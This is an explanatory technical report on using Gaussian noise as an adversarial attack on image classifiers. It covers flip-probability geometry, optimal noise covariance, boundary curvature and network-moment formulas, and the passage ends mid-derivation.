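# Gaussian Noise as an Adversarial Attack on Image Classifiers

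## What does it mean to attack a classifier with Gaussian noise?

In a Gaussian attack on an image classifier, an attacker chooses the mean or covariance of a normal (Gaussian) distribution so that adding random noise from it to an image makes the classifier give a wrong label. This deliberate choice distinguishes the attack from ordinary noise, such as the roughly Gaussian noise that camera sensors add to photographs, which classifiers usually still label correctly.

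The best-known attacks of this kind come from a group at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia. Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem (2018) built the first of them in *Analytic Expressions for Probabilistic Moments of PL-DNN with Gaussian Input*, and Alfadly, Bibi and colleagues (2020) extended the work in *Network Moments*. The later paper disputes a "common belief that Gaussian noise is too simple for such a task". Its stated aim is only to show that such noise can act as an adversary, and it does not claim to match the strongest attacks.

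### Images, logits and labels

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture 28 pixels wide and 28 high becomes a vector x of 784 brightness values, and a colour picture has three values per pixel. The scale differs between papers, and sometimes within one. Brightness may run from 0 to 255 or from 0 to 1, and Bibi and colleagues run their main attack on a scale from −127.5 to 127.5. A change of 0.25 is therefore a quarter of the full range on the 0 to 1 scale, but only a quarter of one grey level on the 0 to 255 scale.

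The classifier uses x to compute a score, called a logit, for each class. The predicted label is the class with the highest logit. A final step, the softmax, usually turns the logits into probabilities, but it keeps their order, so the logits alone determine the label.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the image x that makes the classifier mislabel it while a person still sees the same thing. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that an imperceptible, non-random perturbation could change a network's prediction arbitrarily, and they coined the term "adversarial example" for the altered image. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input very close to a real one. Gaussian attacks don't quite fit this definition, because each draw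 of the noise is random, with only the distribution chosen deliberately, and nothing in the method guarantees that the change is too small to see.

In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label in advance and succeeds only if the classifier gives that label. In a non-targeted attack, any wrong label will do. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this "untargeted" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A targeted attack is never easier than a non-targeted one, because it must raise the chosen class's logit above every other class's, while a non-targeted attack only needs some class's logit to exceed the original class's.

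"Wrong" usually means "different from the label the classifier gave the clean image". If the classifier had already mislabelled the clean image, the noise might correct the label. Alfadly and colleagues avoid this problem in their later experiments by starting from images that the network classifies correctly.

### Mean and covariance in three pixels

A multivariate normal distribution, written N(μ, Σ), is defined by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ. The mean is a vector with one entry per pixel. This report calls it the mean shift, and it is the part of the noise that stays the same in every draw. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of the noise in each pixel, and the other entries measure how much the noise in two pixels varies together. To draw a sample, a program generates one independent standard normal number per pixel, multiplies the resulting vector by a matrix L that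 satisfies LLᵀ = Σ, and adds μ.

Isotropic noise has the same variance σ² in every pixel and no correlation between pixels, so its covariance matrix Σ is σ² times the identity matrix. With a mean of zero, it is also called white noise. For a 784-pixel image, a general covariance matrix has 307,720 separate entries, while an isotropic one is determined by the single number σ². Both KAUST papers fix the covariance to be isotropic to keep the number of variables manageable.

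A made-up classifier on three pixels shows what each ingredient can do. The image is (100, 150, 200), and the two classes are A and B. The logit of A is the first pixel plus 60, the logit of B is the second pixel, and the third pixel affects neither logit. The clean image scores 160 for A and 150 for B, so the label is A with a margin of 10. The table lists four kinds of noise.

| Noise | Mean shift | Covariance | One draw | Draws that change the label |
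|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | (0, 0, 0) | variance 25 in each pixel, no correlation | (+3, −6, +1) | 8% |
| Pixels 1 and 2 move together | (0, 0, 0) | variance 25 in each pixel, covariance +24 between pixels 1 and 2 | (+6, +5, −2) | practically none |
| Pixels 1 and 2 move oppositely | (0, 0, 0) | variance 25 in each pixel, covariance −24 between pixels 1 and 2 | (−6, +7, +2) | 16% |
| Shifted isotropic | (−10, +10, 0) | as for white noise | (−7, +4, +1) | 92% |

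The percentages follow from how the noise changes the margin. It adds its first entry minus its second, and the variance of that difference is 25 + 25 minus twice the covariance between the two pixels. This is 50 for white noise, 2 when the pixels move together and 98 when they move in opposite directions. All four distributions have the same total variance, 75, so the covariance only affects the direction of the randomness. Directing more of it toward the boundary between the two labels doubles the share of successful draws. Shifting the mean has a much larger effect because it changes the average margin from +10 to −10. Zero-mean noise leaves that average at +10 whatever its covariance, so on this classifier fewer than half of the draws can flip the label.

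If the covariance shrinks to zero, the randomness disappears and leaves an ordinary adversarial perturbation equal to μ. The published attacks are fairly close to this case. In their targeted attack on handwritten digits, Bibi and colleagues let the mean move each pixel by up to 30 grey levels but cap the variance at 2 (a standard deviation of about 1.4 levels), so the mean accounts for most of the perturbation.

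### Three meanings of success

An attack with a fixed perturbation works if it changes the label. When the perturbation is random noise, "the attack works" could mean at least three things, and these definitions can give very different results.

The weakest is that one draw fools the network. White noise in the table flips only 8% of draws, but an attacker who can draw 50 times and keep whichever image works has about a 98% chance of finding one. A stronger claim is that most draws fool the network, so that an attacker could send a fresh draw without checking it first. This is a statement about the fooling rate, the share of draws whose label changes. (Many papers use the same phrase for the share of images whose label changes, which is a different quantity.)

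Bibi and colleagues use a third meaning, in which a network is fooled in expectation when a wrong class has the highest logit after averaging over the noise. This definition is mathematically convenient because formulas called network moments approximate the average without sampling, so an optimiser can adjust the noise's mean and variance directly.

For the three-pixel classifier, the second and third meanings agree. Its margin under Gaussian noise is normally distributed, so the average margin is negative exactly when more than half of the draws are. The two meanings can disagree for a deep network. For example, three classes A, B and C might receive logits of 10, 6 and 0 in half of the draws and 0, 6 and 10 in the rest. Class B has the highest average logit, 6 against 5 for A and C, but the network never predicts B, so a targeted attack towards B would succeed in expectation even though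 it fails in every draw.

So an attack that fools the classifier in expectation has to be checked by sampling, and both papers did this for the targeted attack. Alfadly and colleagues took ten draws from the optimised distribution for an image of the digit 9 and confirmed that at least 90% of the label flips were to the target. That supports the "most draws" reading, but ten draws is a small sample, and nine successes in ten would be compatible with a true rate from about 56% to nearly 100% at 95% confidence.

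### Size, access and the standard attacks

Papers in this field often measure the size of a perturbation by its L2 norm or its L-infinity norm. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The mean shift (−10, +10, 0) has an L2 norm of about 14.1 and an L-infinity norm of 10.

These measures suit random noise less well than a fixed perturbation. White noise with standard deviation σ on n pixels has an L2 norm close to σ times the square root of n, so a standard deviation of 5 on a 784-pixel image gives about 140. Its L-infinity norm has no upper bound, since a normal variable can take any value, and the largest deviation among 784 pixels usually exceeds three standard deviations. An attacker can strictly limit the noise's mean and variance, as Bibi and colleagues do, but cannot limit every draw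 without clipping the noise afterwards. This complicates comparison with attacks that obey a strict limit.

Most of those attacks are gradient-based, which means that they follow the derivative of the loss or the logits with respect to the pixels. Three of them serve as reference points:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes one step. It moves every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the derivative of the loss.
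- Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps of this kind and, after each one, brings the image back inside an allowed region around the original, such as an L-infinity ball. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that it is about the strongest attack that first derivatives allow.
- DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looks for the smallest L2 change that alters the label. It treats the classifier as linear near the current image, steps to the nearest boundary of that linear version, and repeats until the label changes.

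An image's boundary distance is the length of the smallest perturbation that changes its label. For the three-pixel classifier it is about 7.1, the length of (−5, +5, 0). DeepFool would find this perturbation in one step, plus a tiny push to cross the boundary. On a real network, DeepFool is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. But the perturbation it returns does change the label, so its length is an upper bound on the boundary distance.

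FGSM, PGD and DeepFool in their basic form are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network and can compute its derivatives. The KAUST attacks need the same access because they replace the network near the chosen image with a simpler one built from the original's derivatives. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send images to the model and see its outputs. NIST separates cases where the model returns scores from harder ones where it returns only a label, and says recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

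Black-box attacks can also use Gaussian noise to search for a perturbation. A search method can add Gaussian noise to a candidate image, query the model on each noisy copy, and move the candidate toward the copies that score better. Natural evolution strategies, which NIST lists among the score-based methods, commonly work this way. The attacker finally submits one fixed image. The noise distribution is itself the attack when a new draw is also meant to fool the classifier, and only a means of search when the attacker needs one particular image. The 50-draw attacker above is therefore searching, even though the winning image is itself a draw of white noise.

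### The datasets and networks

Nearly all the direct evidence on Gaussian attacks comes from a few datasets and two network designs. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each, in ten classes. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and the version in these experiments has 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation images. Alfadly and colleagues add a set of 35,887 frontal photographs of faces, each showing one of seven emotions.

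LeNet, the network for MNIST, goes back to LeCun, Bottou and colleagues' work on handwriting recognition in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998). Their check-reading system processed several million checks a day. Bibi and colleagues attack a four-layer version of LeNet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured a 1% test error for their own LeNet on MNIST, so classifying the clean images is close to solved.

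AlexNet, the network used for ImageNet, is larger than LeNet, with 60 million parameters. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained it on 1.3 million images, and its top prediction was wrong on 39.7% of test images. For the faces, Alfadly and colleagues trained a variant of AlexNet that reached 64% accuracy. LeNet dates from 1998 and AlexNet from 2012, so a fooling rate on either is weak evidence about current classifiers.

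## Why does ordinary Gaussian noise rarely change the label, and how much does the covariance help?

White noise changed the label in 8% of draws on the three-pixel classifier, where its typical length was only about 1.2 times the boundary distance. On a photograph with 150,528 pixel values, noise of the same relative length practically never changes the label. White noise spreads its energy evenly over all directions, and the nearest boundary lies in just one of them, so with this many dimensions hardly any of the noise points toward the boundary. A better covariance matrix can concentrate the noise on the line that leads to the boundary, but half of the draws will still go the wrong way along that line unless the mean is also shifted.

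### The flip probability at a flat boundary

Suppose a flat boundary separates two classes and an image lies at distance m from it. Let w be the unit vector that points from the image straight at the boundary. For a linear classifier, w is the gradient of the wrong class's logit minus the right class's logit, rescaled to length 1. Noise z moves the image toward the boundary by the dot product wᵀz, so the label changes exactly when wᵀz exceeds m. Movement parallel to the boundary doesn't affect the label.

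If z comes from a zero-mean normal distribution with covariance Σ, then wᵀz is also normal, with mean zero and variance wᵀΣw. So

flip probability = Φ(−m / √(wᵀΣw)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. For a photograph of this size, Σ has more than 11 billion separate entries, yet it affects the result only through the single number wᵀΣw, the variance of the noise in the direction of the boundary. On the three-pixel classifier, where m is 7.07, wᵀΣw is 25 for white noise and 49 for the noise that moves the first two pixels oppositely, which gives the 8% and 16% in the earlier table.

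Isotropic noise has wᵀΣw = σ² whatever the direction of w. With d pixel values, nearly every draw has a length close to R = σ√d, so

flip probability = Φ(−m√d / R).

To keep the same flip rate as images get larger, the noise therefore has to grow in proportion to √d times the boundary distance.

Many ImageNet networks take colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, so d is 150,528 and √d is about 388. White noise as long as the boundary distance (R = m) changes the label with probability Φ(−388), which has more than 32,000 zeros after the decimal point. A flip rate of 1% needs an argument of −2.33, so R must be 388m / 2.33, or about 167m. The same rate needs only 12m for an MNIST digit, which has 784 values, and 24m for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. The 167m is spread over all 150,528 pixel values, so the standard deviation in each is only 0.43m.

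The result for linear classifiers goes back at least to *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), which showed that their robustness to random noise exceeds their robustness to adversarial perturbations by a factor proportional to √d. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues used the same relation to infer the distance to the decision boundary from the error rate in noise. If noise with σ = 0.1 makes a linear model misclassify a CIFAR-10 image in 1% of draws, the boundary must be 0.23 away from the image, while a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away. A low error rate in noise is therefore compatible with a boundary very close to the image. Ford and colleagues argue that it even predicts one, and that adversarial examples can be explained without assuming a strangely shaped boundary.

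### The best possible covariance

An attacker who could choose Σ freely would make it larger, so a fair comparison needs a limit. The usual limit fixes the trace of Σ, which is the sum of the pixel variances and equals the average squared length of zero-mean noise. We write this sum as R², so R is again the typical length of the noise.

The attacker now wants to maximise wᵀΣw. This quantity can't exceed the largest eigenvalue of Σ, which can't exceed the trace because a covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The matrix Σ = R²wwᵀ reaches both limits. It has rank one, so all of the noise lies on a single line. Each draw is gRw, where g is a standard normal scalar. Since w is the direction of the gradient, the best zero-mean noise is a gradient step with a random sign and length.

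Ginodi proved this optimum in his 2010 master's thesis, *Gaussian Robust Classification*, which is about training classifiers that tolerate noise. In his setup, an adversary chooses the covariance, under a limit on its trace, to maximise a linear classifier's expected hinge loss (a penalty for examples classified wrongly or by too small a margin). This expected loss depends on the covariance only through wᵀΣw, and increases as wᵀΣw increases. The flip probability has the same property, so the same matrix is optimal for both.

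With this covariance the flip probability is Φ(−m/R), which does not depend on the dimension. At R = m, the noise changes the label in 16% of draws. Half of the draws move away from the boundary, and about a third of the rest are long enough to cross it. White noise needs R = 388m to reach the same rate on the photograph. The covariance can therefore recover the whole factor of √d, but only because the attacker used the gradient to choose it. An attacker who knows the gradient can also change the label every time with a fixed step along w that is slightly longer than m.

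Most of this gain can depend on correlations between pixels. If the noise in different pixels must be independent, the best choice puts all the variance into the pixel with the largest gradient. When the gradient has the same size in every pixel, no choice of per-pixel variances beats white noise.

When the average squared length is limited to less than m², random noise sometimes crosses the boundary, which a fixed step can never do. At R = m/2, rank-one noise changes the label in 2.3% of draws. The best combination moves the mean m/4 toward the boundary, puts the remaining variance along the same line, and changes the label in 4.2% of draws. The advantage of randomness comes partly from limiting the average rather than each draw, since every successful draw is still at least m long.

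### Why zero-mean noise stays below one half

Zero-mean Gaussian noise is equally likely to be z or −z. If adding z moves the image across a flat decision boundary, adding −z moves it further from the boundary, so at most one of the pair changes the label. For some pairs, neither does, so the flip rate stays below one half for every covariance and noise strength.

The argument extends to targeted attacks on a model with many classes, as long as every logit is a linear function of the pixels near the image. To produce the target label, the noise must at least raise the target's logit above the original class's. This happens only on the far side of a flat boundary, so fewer than half of the draws can produce the target label. Averaging the logits over zero-mean noise doesn't change the model's prediction either, because each average equals the logit on the clean image.

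Non-targeted attacks can exceed the limit of half the draws when there are three or more classes. For example, suppose an image of class A lies midway between two parallel boundaries, each at distance m, with class B beyond one and class C beyond the other. If a draw z of rank-one noise reaches B, then −z reaches C. The noise flips the label in 32% of draws at R = m, and this share approaches 100% as the noise grows, even though B and C each receive less than half of the draws.

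A mean shift μ has no such ceiling. It changes the flip probability at a flat boundary to

Φ((wᵀμ − m) / √(wᵀΣw)),

which passes one half as soon as wᵀμ exceeds m. If the shifted image lies inside the target class's region, the attacker can shrink the covariance and bring the success rate as close to 100% as desired.

In the KAUST group's targeted attack on MNIST, the mean shift dominates even more than the limits on each pixel suggest. When the gradient is equally large in every pixel, the permitted shifts together move the image 840 grey levels toward the boundary, while the standard deviation of the noise in that direction is at most 1.4 levels.

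White noise can change the label in more than half of draws if the boundary is strongly curved. For example, if a classifier gives label A inside a ball around the image and label B everywhere outside, white noise longer than the ball's radius changes the label in nearly every draw.

### Smooth noise

Between white noise and the rank-one matrix lie covariances that contain only some information about the gradient. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, proved a covariance theorem that applies to all of them. They scale Σ to have trace 1 and ask how much to magnify the noise before it changes the label with probability at least ε. For a linear classifier and ε below one third, the answer lies between

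ζ₁m / √(wᵀΣw) and ζ₂m / √(wᵀΣw),

with ζ₁ = 1/√(2 ln(1/ε)) and ζ₂ = 1/√(1 − √(3ε)). At ε = 1% the two constants are 0.33 and 1.10, and the exact flip formula gives 0.43. On a linear classifier the exact formula is sharper, but the bounds can be extended to boundaries that bend a little.

The theorem is easier to interpret if we split the noise along the eigenvectors of Σ, which are perpendicular. Then wᵀΣw is the average of the variances in these directions, each weighted by the share of the gradient's squared length in that direction. If the gradient points in a random direction, each share averages 1/d. A covariance chosen without knowledge of the model therefore puts no more variance in the direction of the boundary, on average, than white noise does. Franceschi and colleagues show that the factor also stays close to √d for most gradient directions, unless a few directions hold much of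 the variance.

Smooth noise, in which neighbouring pixels change together, works better than white noise only if the gradient favours smooth patterns. Suppose the noise has equal variance in k smooth directions and none elsewhere, and these directions hold a share s of the gradient's squared norm. The variance toward the boundary is then sR²/k, compared with R²/d for white noise. Smoothing therefore helps only if s is greater than k/d, and it reduces the required noise norm by a factor of √(sd/k).

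Dividing the 224 by 224 image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, with one noise value per colour in each block, leaves 2,352 free values, so k is d/64 and the break-even share is 1.6%. If these coarse patterns hold 10% of the gradient's energy, a figure assumed here for illustration, the required length falls by a factor of √6.4, or about 2.5, and a 1% flip rate needs 66m instead of 167m. If the share were only 1%, the noise would have to be 1.25 times longer than unsmoothed noise. Even if the patterns held all of the energy, the required length would fall only by a factor of 8, to 21m.

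The table gives the typical length that each kind of noise needs, in multiples of m, for a flat boundary and 150,528 pixel values.

| Draws that change the label | White noise | Block noise, 10% of the gradient's energy | Rank-one noise along the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 167 | 66 | 0.43 |
| 16% | 388 | 153 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 1,531 | 605 | 3.9 |
| 49% | about 15,500 | about 6,100 | 40 |

An attacker who knows the gradient can do much better, even with smooth noise. The best covariance within the block patterns has rank one and points along the part of the gradient that lies in those patterns. At a share of 10%, a 1% flip rate then needs a length of 1.4m. A mean shift in the same direction always crosses the boundary once it is longer than 3.2m. Most of the improvement therefore comes from knowing the gradient, while the restriction to smooth patterns increases the length needed. These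 results don't show whether people notice smooth noise less.

### Random noise and searches in random subspaces

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied an attacker who can use only k randomly chosen directions. When k = 1, which they call random noise, the attacker moves forward or backward along that direction until the label changes. When k is larger, they call the noise semi-random, because the attacker searches the subspace spanned by the random directions for the shortest perturbation that changes the label.

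For linear classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues proved that the shortest perturbation that changes the label within a random k-dimensional subspace has a length of about √(d/k) times m. Here d is the input dimension, and m is the length of the shortest such perturbation in the whole space. For a single random direction, the length is about √d times m. If the attacker can use 1% of the dimensions, it is about 10m, which is far closer to the worst case than to random noise. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that classifiers remain vulnerable to noise that is mostly random and "only mildly adversarial".

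A random k-dimensional subspace contains about k/d of the gradient's energy, which is the break-even share for smooth noise, so Gaussian noise spread evenly over the subspace would do no better than white noise. The gain comes entirely from the search, which finds the part of the gradient inside the subspace and follows it.

The result is more precise for larger k. With the confidence parameter set to 0.05, the proven range is within about 14% of √(d/k) times m when k is at least 250. For a single direction, the range is much wider, from 0.3 to 33 times √d times m, because some directions run almost parallel to the boundary.

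Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on LeNet with MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on two ImageNet networks, VGG-F and VGG-19. For each network they averaged over 1,000 images, with a new random subspace for each image. The subspaces had between d/4 and d/100 dimensions, and the measured length averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. VGG-19 averaged 1.04 at d/100, with a standard deviation of 0.08. These results strongly support the formula for subspaces of that size, but they don't test a single random direction, since d/100 is still about 1,500 dimensions for an ImageNet photograph.

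They also tried a structured subspace, built from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". A combination of these words that they describe as imperceptible made the network label the image a pineapple. This suggests that a designed set of patterns can behave much like a random one, but it is only one image.

### How flat are the boundaries of real networks?

The analysis so far assumes a flat decision boundary, but deep networks have curved ones. This assumption is less likely to hold for random noise, which must be hundreds of times larger than the distance to the boundary before it has much chance of crossing. A boundary that looks flat close to the image may curve considerably over that range.

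Fawzi and colleagues handle this with a condition on curvature. They define the curvature of the boundary between two classes as one divided by the radius of the largest ball that fits against it at its tightest point, on the tighter side. If that radius is at least 5d/k times the boundary distance, times a further constant of at least 1, the linear result still holds, with its lower bound multiplied by 0.875 and its upper bound by 1.45. For a single random direction in an ImageNet photograph, the radius would have to be more than 750,000 times the boundary distance. Curvature is difficult to measure directly in so many dimensions, so they estimated it from two-dimensional slices, and for one of the networks found it small enough to meet the condition when k = d/1,000. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the formula may also hold for boundaries that are much more sharply curved.

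Franceschi and colleagues use a weaker condition, which they call "locally approximately flat". Within a chosen radius of the image, the boundary must stay within γm of the plane tangent to it at the point closest to the image. The covariance theorem then still holds, with its lower bound multiplied by 1 − γ, its upper bound by 1 + γ, and slightly wider constants. For white noise and a 1% flip rate, the radius has to be more than 430 times the image's distance to the boundary. They note that the result still holds if the condition is met only with high probability. Otherwise, a few odd corners of the boundary would rule out every real network.

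With more than two classes, the lower bound also weakens, because noise can change the label to more than one wrong class. In the formula for ζ₁, ε becomes ε divided by the number of wrong classes. For 1,000 classes and a 15% flip rate, this lowers ζ₁ from 0.51 to 0.24. In the paper's experiments, the uncorrected constant still gave a valid lower bound.

Their first test on a deep network used VGG-19 and 200 ImageNet images. For each image, they found the smallest ball of noise in which 1.5% of random draws changed the label, and they estimated the distance to the boundary with DeepFool. They repeated this for several norms, which give the ball different shapes. A prediction proportional to √d, with a constant fitted on a linear MNIST classifier, closely matched the measurements for every norm. The noise was uniform inside the ball rather than Gaussian, but for the L2 norm this hardly matters,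 because in so many dimensions the two behave almost identically at a flat boundary.

Ford and colleagues tested isotropic Gaussian noise on several CIFAR-10 networks and an ImageNet network. For each image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. For most images, the two were related almost as they would be if the decision boundary were flat. In one example, a network labeled a photograph of a panda "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws of noise with σ = 0.08 on the 0 to 1 scale. At that rate, a flat boundary would be 0.246 from the photograph, and PGD found an image with that label at 0.189.

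The largest departure from the flat-boundary formula came from a CIFAR-10 network that had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). Noise flipped its labels more easily than the formula predicts for a boundary at that distance. Curvature may not be the reason, because Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found that adversarial training makes the boundaries of CIFAR-10 networks flatter. They also found that it usually increases the number of different classes close to an image. This could explain the departure, since several boundaries at similar distances give the noise more chances to cross one.

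Paiton and colleagues measured curvature at boundary points around 50 test images. At every point, the boundary curved one way in some directions and the opposite way in others. It was much flatter in random directions than in directions found by an adversarial search. This is consistent with the √d formula working well for white noise, which moves an image almost entirely in random directions. It gives less reason to trust the flat approximation when the covariance is concentrated on adversarial directions, where the boundary bends most. But such noise needs to move the image only about one boundary distance, so the approximation has to hold over a much shorter range.

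Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to derive a bound that holds for a decision boundary of any shape. If isotropic noise causes errors with probability p, and p is below one half, then at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(p) of an error. In the CIFAR-10 example this distance is again 0.23. The bound is on the distance from the noisy images, not from the clean one, so it can't replace the formula for a flat boundary. Still, even when noise alone rarely changes the label, a small further change in the right direction would change it for at least half of the noisy copies.

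Franceschi and colleagues ran the broadest test of unequal covariance. They added Gaussian noise only to nearly white pixels, with more variance in the brighter ones. For each of 30,000 ImageNet images, they set the noise to the same total variance, then scaled it up until it changed VGG-19's label in 15% of draws. If the gradient were unrelated to the white pixels, the required noise length should be between 0.5√d and 2√d times the distance to the boundary, however many white pixels the image had. Most measurements roughly fit this range, but images with many white pixels sometimes exceeded the upper limit.

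Franceschi and colleagues suggest that the position of white pixels is related to what the classifier responds to, because these pixels often belong to the background. If the boundary is flat, the flip formula implies that the noise for images above the upper limit had less than a quarter of the variance in the direction of the boundary that white noise of the same total strength would have had. Changing the covariance made the noise less effective for those images. The pattern came from the brightness of the picture, and nothing aligned it with the network's gradient.

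## How can the effect of Gaussian noise on a network be calculated?

In a linear classifier, zero-mean noise leaves every average logit unchanged, whatever the noise's covariance. Neural networks behave differently because they contain ReLUs (rectified linear units), which replace negative inputs with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Noise that raises a ReLU's input can raise its output, but noise that lowers the input can't push the output below zero. The increases and decreases therefore no longer cancel, and the average output rises. Network moments, which are formulas for computing the average logits without sampling, account for this effect.

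An attacker could also estimate the effect by Monte Carlo sampling, running many noisy copies of the image through the network and averaging the logits. Sampling works on any network, but halving the error takes four times as many copies.

### The average output of one ReLU

Suppose the input X of a ReLU is normal with mean m and standard deviation s. Integrating over the positive part of the bell curve gives

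E[max(X, 0)] = mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s),

where φ is the density of a standard normal variable and Φ has the same meaning as before.

The derivatives of this formula give the separate effects of the mean m and the standard deviation s on the average output. Raising m by a small amount raises the average output by Φ(m/s) times that amount. Raising s by a small amount raises it by φ(m/s) times that amount, a factor that is always below 0.4 and shrinks quickly once m is a few standard deviations from zero. Variance therefore matters mainly for ReLUs whose input is already near the switching point. Because φ is always positive, more variance can only increase the average output.

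### A logit that wins on average but loses most draws

In a toy network with one ReLU, variance alone can change the expected label. The logit of class B is the ReLU's output, and the logit of class A is fixed at 0.3. On the clean image, the ReLU's input is −1, so B's logit is 0 and the label is A. The table compares different kinds of Gaussian noise added to that input.

| Noise | Mean of the input | Standard deviation | Average logit of B | Draws labelled B |
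|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, zero-mean | −1 | 1 | 0.083 | 10% |
| Stronger, zero-mean | −1 | 2 | 0.396 | 26% |
| Very strong, zero-mean | −1 | 10 | 3.51 | 45% |
| Mean shift of 1.4, little variance | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.400 | 98% |

At a standard deviation of 2, the average logit of B exceeds A's logit of 0.3, so the attack succeeds in expectation, but the network still classifies the input as A in 74% of draws. The ReLU's input is negative in 69% of draws, which makes its output exactly zero. In the other 31%, the output averages 1.28, which is large enough to raise the overall average above 0.3.

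Increasing the standard deviation raises the average logit of B without limit, but the share of draws labelled B stays below one half, as with any zero-mean noise at a flat boundary. The mean shift in the last row produces almost the same average logit as the noise in the second row, but it changes the input less and succeeds in nearly every draw.

The toy network exaggerates the difference. In a real classifier, each logit adds up the outputs of many ReLUs, and the sum is often closer to a normal distribution, whose mean and median are equal. Of two classes, the one with the higher average logit then usually also wins in most draws, though this isn't guaranteed.

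### From one ReLU to a small network

The next step is a network with three parts: an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector), a layer of ReLUs and a second affine map. In symbols,

g(x) = B max(Ax + c₁, 0) + c₂,

where x is the noisy image and the maximum applies to each entry separately. Each row of A holds the weights of one hidden unit, which is a ReLU together with its input. The matrix B then combines the hidden units into logits. Convolutions fit this form too, because a convolution is also a matrix multiplication.

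If x is normal with mean μ and covariance Σ, then Ax + c₁ is normal with mean Aμ + c₁ and covariance AΣAᵀ. Every hidden unit v therefore has a normal input with a known mean m_v and standard deviation s_v. The one-ReLU formula applies to each unit, and the average logit of class i is

E[gᵢ] = Σ_v B(i,v) · [m_vΦ(m_v/s_v) + s_vφ(m_v/s_v)] + c₂(i).

This result is exact for any Gaussian input. It doesn't depend on the correlations between hidden units, because the average of a sum depends only on the average of each term. The covariance of the noise affects the average logits only through the variance that reaches each hidden unit, which is aᵀΣa for a unit with weights a. Extra variance could only help class B in the toy network, but in this larger network it can raise or lower a logit, depending on the signs of the weights in B.

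In the targeted attack on MNIST by Bibi and colleagues, the mean shift has a much larger effect than the variance. The permitted variance raises a hidden unit's average output by at most 0.56 times the length of its weight vector, while the permitted shift can move the unit's input by at least 30 times that length.

### Two-stage linearization of a deep network

LeNet and AlexNet have several layers of ReLUs, so the exact formula doesn't apply to them directly. Bibi and colleagues keep one ReLU layer and replace everything before and after it with affine maps. They proceed as follows:

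1. Choose an image x₀ and a ReLU layer l.
2. Run x₀ through the network up to layer l, and compute the derivative of that layer's inputs with respect to the pixels. This derivative is the matrix A, and the constant c₁ makes the affine map agree with the network at x₀.
3. Do the same for the part after layer l, starting from that layer's outputs for x₀. This gives B and c₂.
4. Put A, c₁, B and c₂ into the formula for the small network.

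At x₀, the simplified network gives exactly the same logits as the original. If the network contains only affine maps, ReLUs and max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small patch), the logits still match under noise as long as no unit outside layer l switches. Once the noise switches some of them, the simplified network is wrong, because it keeps each of those units permanently on or off.

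Keeping one ReLU layer without linearizing it allows zero-mean noise to change the network's average output. *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models* (2025) takes the simpler approach of linearizing every layer and finds that the average output then equals the output without noise.

Choosing which layer to keep involves a trade-off between accuracy and memory. Alfadly and colleagues compared LeNet's scores with those of its simplified version on one randomly chosen MNIST image at several noise levels. At the lowest level, the distance between the two sets of scores was 0.024 when they kept the first ReLU layer and 0.033 when they kept the second or third. At four times that noise level, the distances were 0.098 and 0.133. Keeping the first layer was therefore clearly the most accurate choice in this small test.

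They nevertheless keep the last ReLU layer in most experiments, because early layers have far more units. In AlexNet the last hidden layer has 4,096 units, so A and B together hold about 620 million numbers for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer has roughly 250,000 units and would need about 38 billion. The network is also already affine after the last ReLU layer, so all the error comes from the part before that layer.

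Building A also takes a lot of computation. The usual method takes one backward pass through the network for each hidden unit, or 4,096 passes for AlexNet. An attacker could instead run 4,096 noisy copies of the image through the network and estimate each average logit with a standard error of about 1.6% of that logit's standard deviation. The formula saves work when an optimiser tries many noise distributions around one image, because A and B stay fixed while the mean and variance change.

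### Price's theorem and the variance of the logits

The variance of a logit across noise draws has to be calculated separately from its average. It depends on how the hidden units vary together, so calculating it requires the average product of two ReLU outputs, E[max(X₁, 0) max(X₂, 0)], for every pair of units.

Price's theorem, a 1958 result from signal processing, makes this average easier to find. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are jointly normal with covariance σ₁₂. Under the theorem, the derivative of a function's average with respect to σ₁₂ equals the average of the function's derivative taken once in X₁ and once in X₂. Bibi and colleagues extend the theorem to more variables and to functions that aren't products of one-variable functions.

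The first derivative of a ReLU is a step from 0 to 1, and the second is an infinitely narrow spike at zero. Differentiating the average product twice with respect to σ₁₂ therefore leaves the average of two spikes. If both inputs have mean zero, this is just the joint normal density at the origin,

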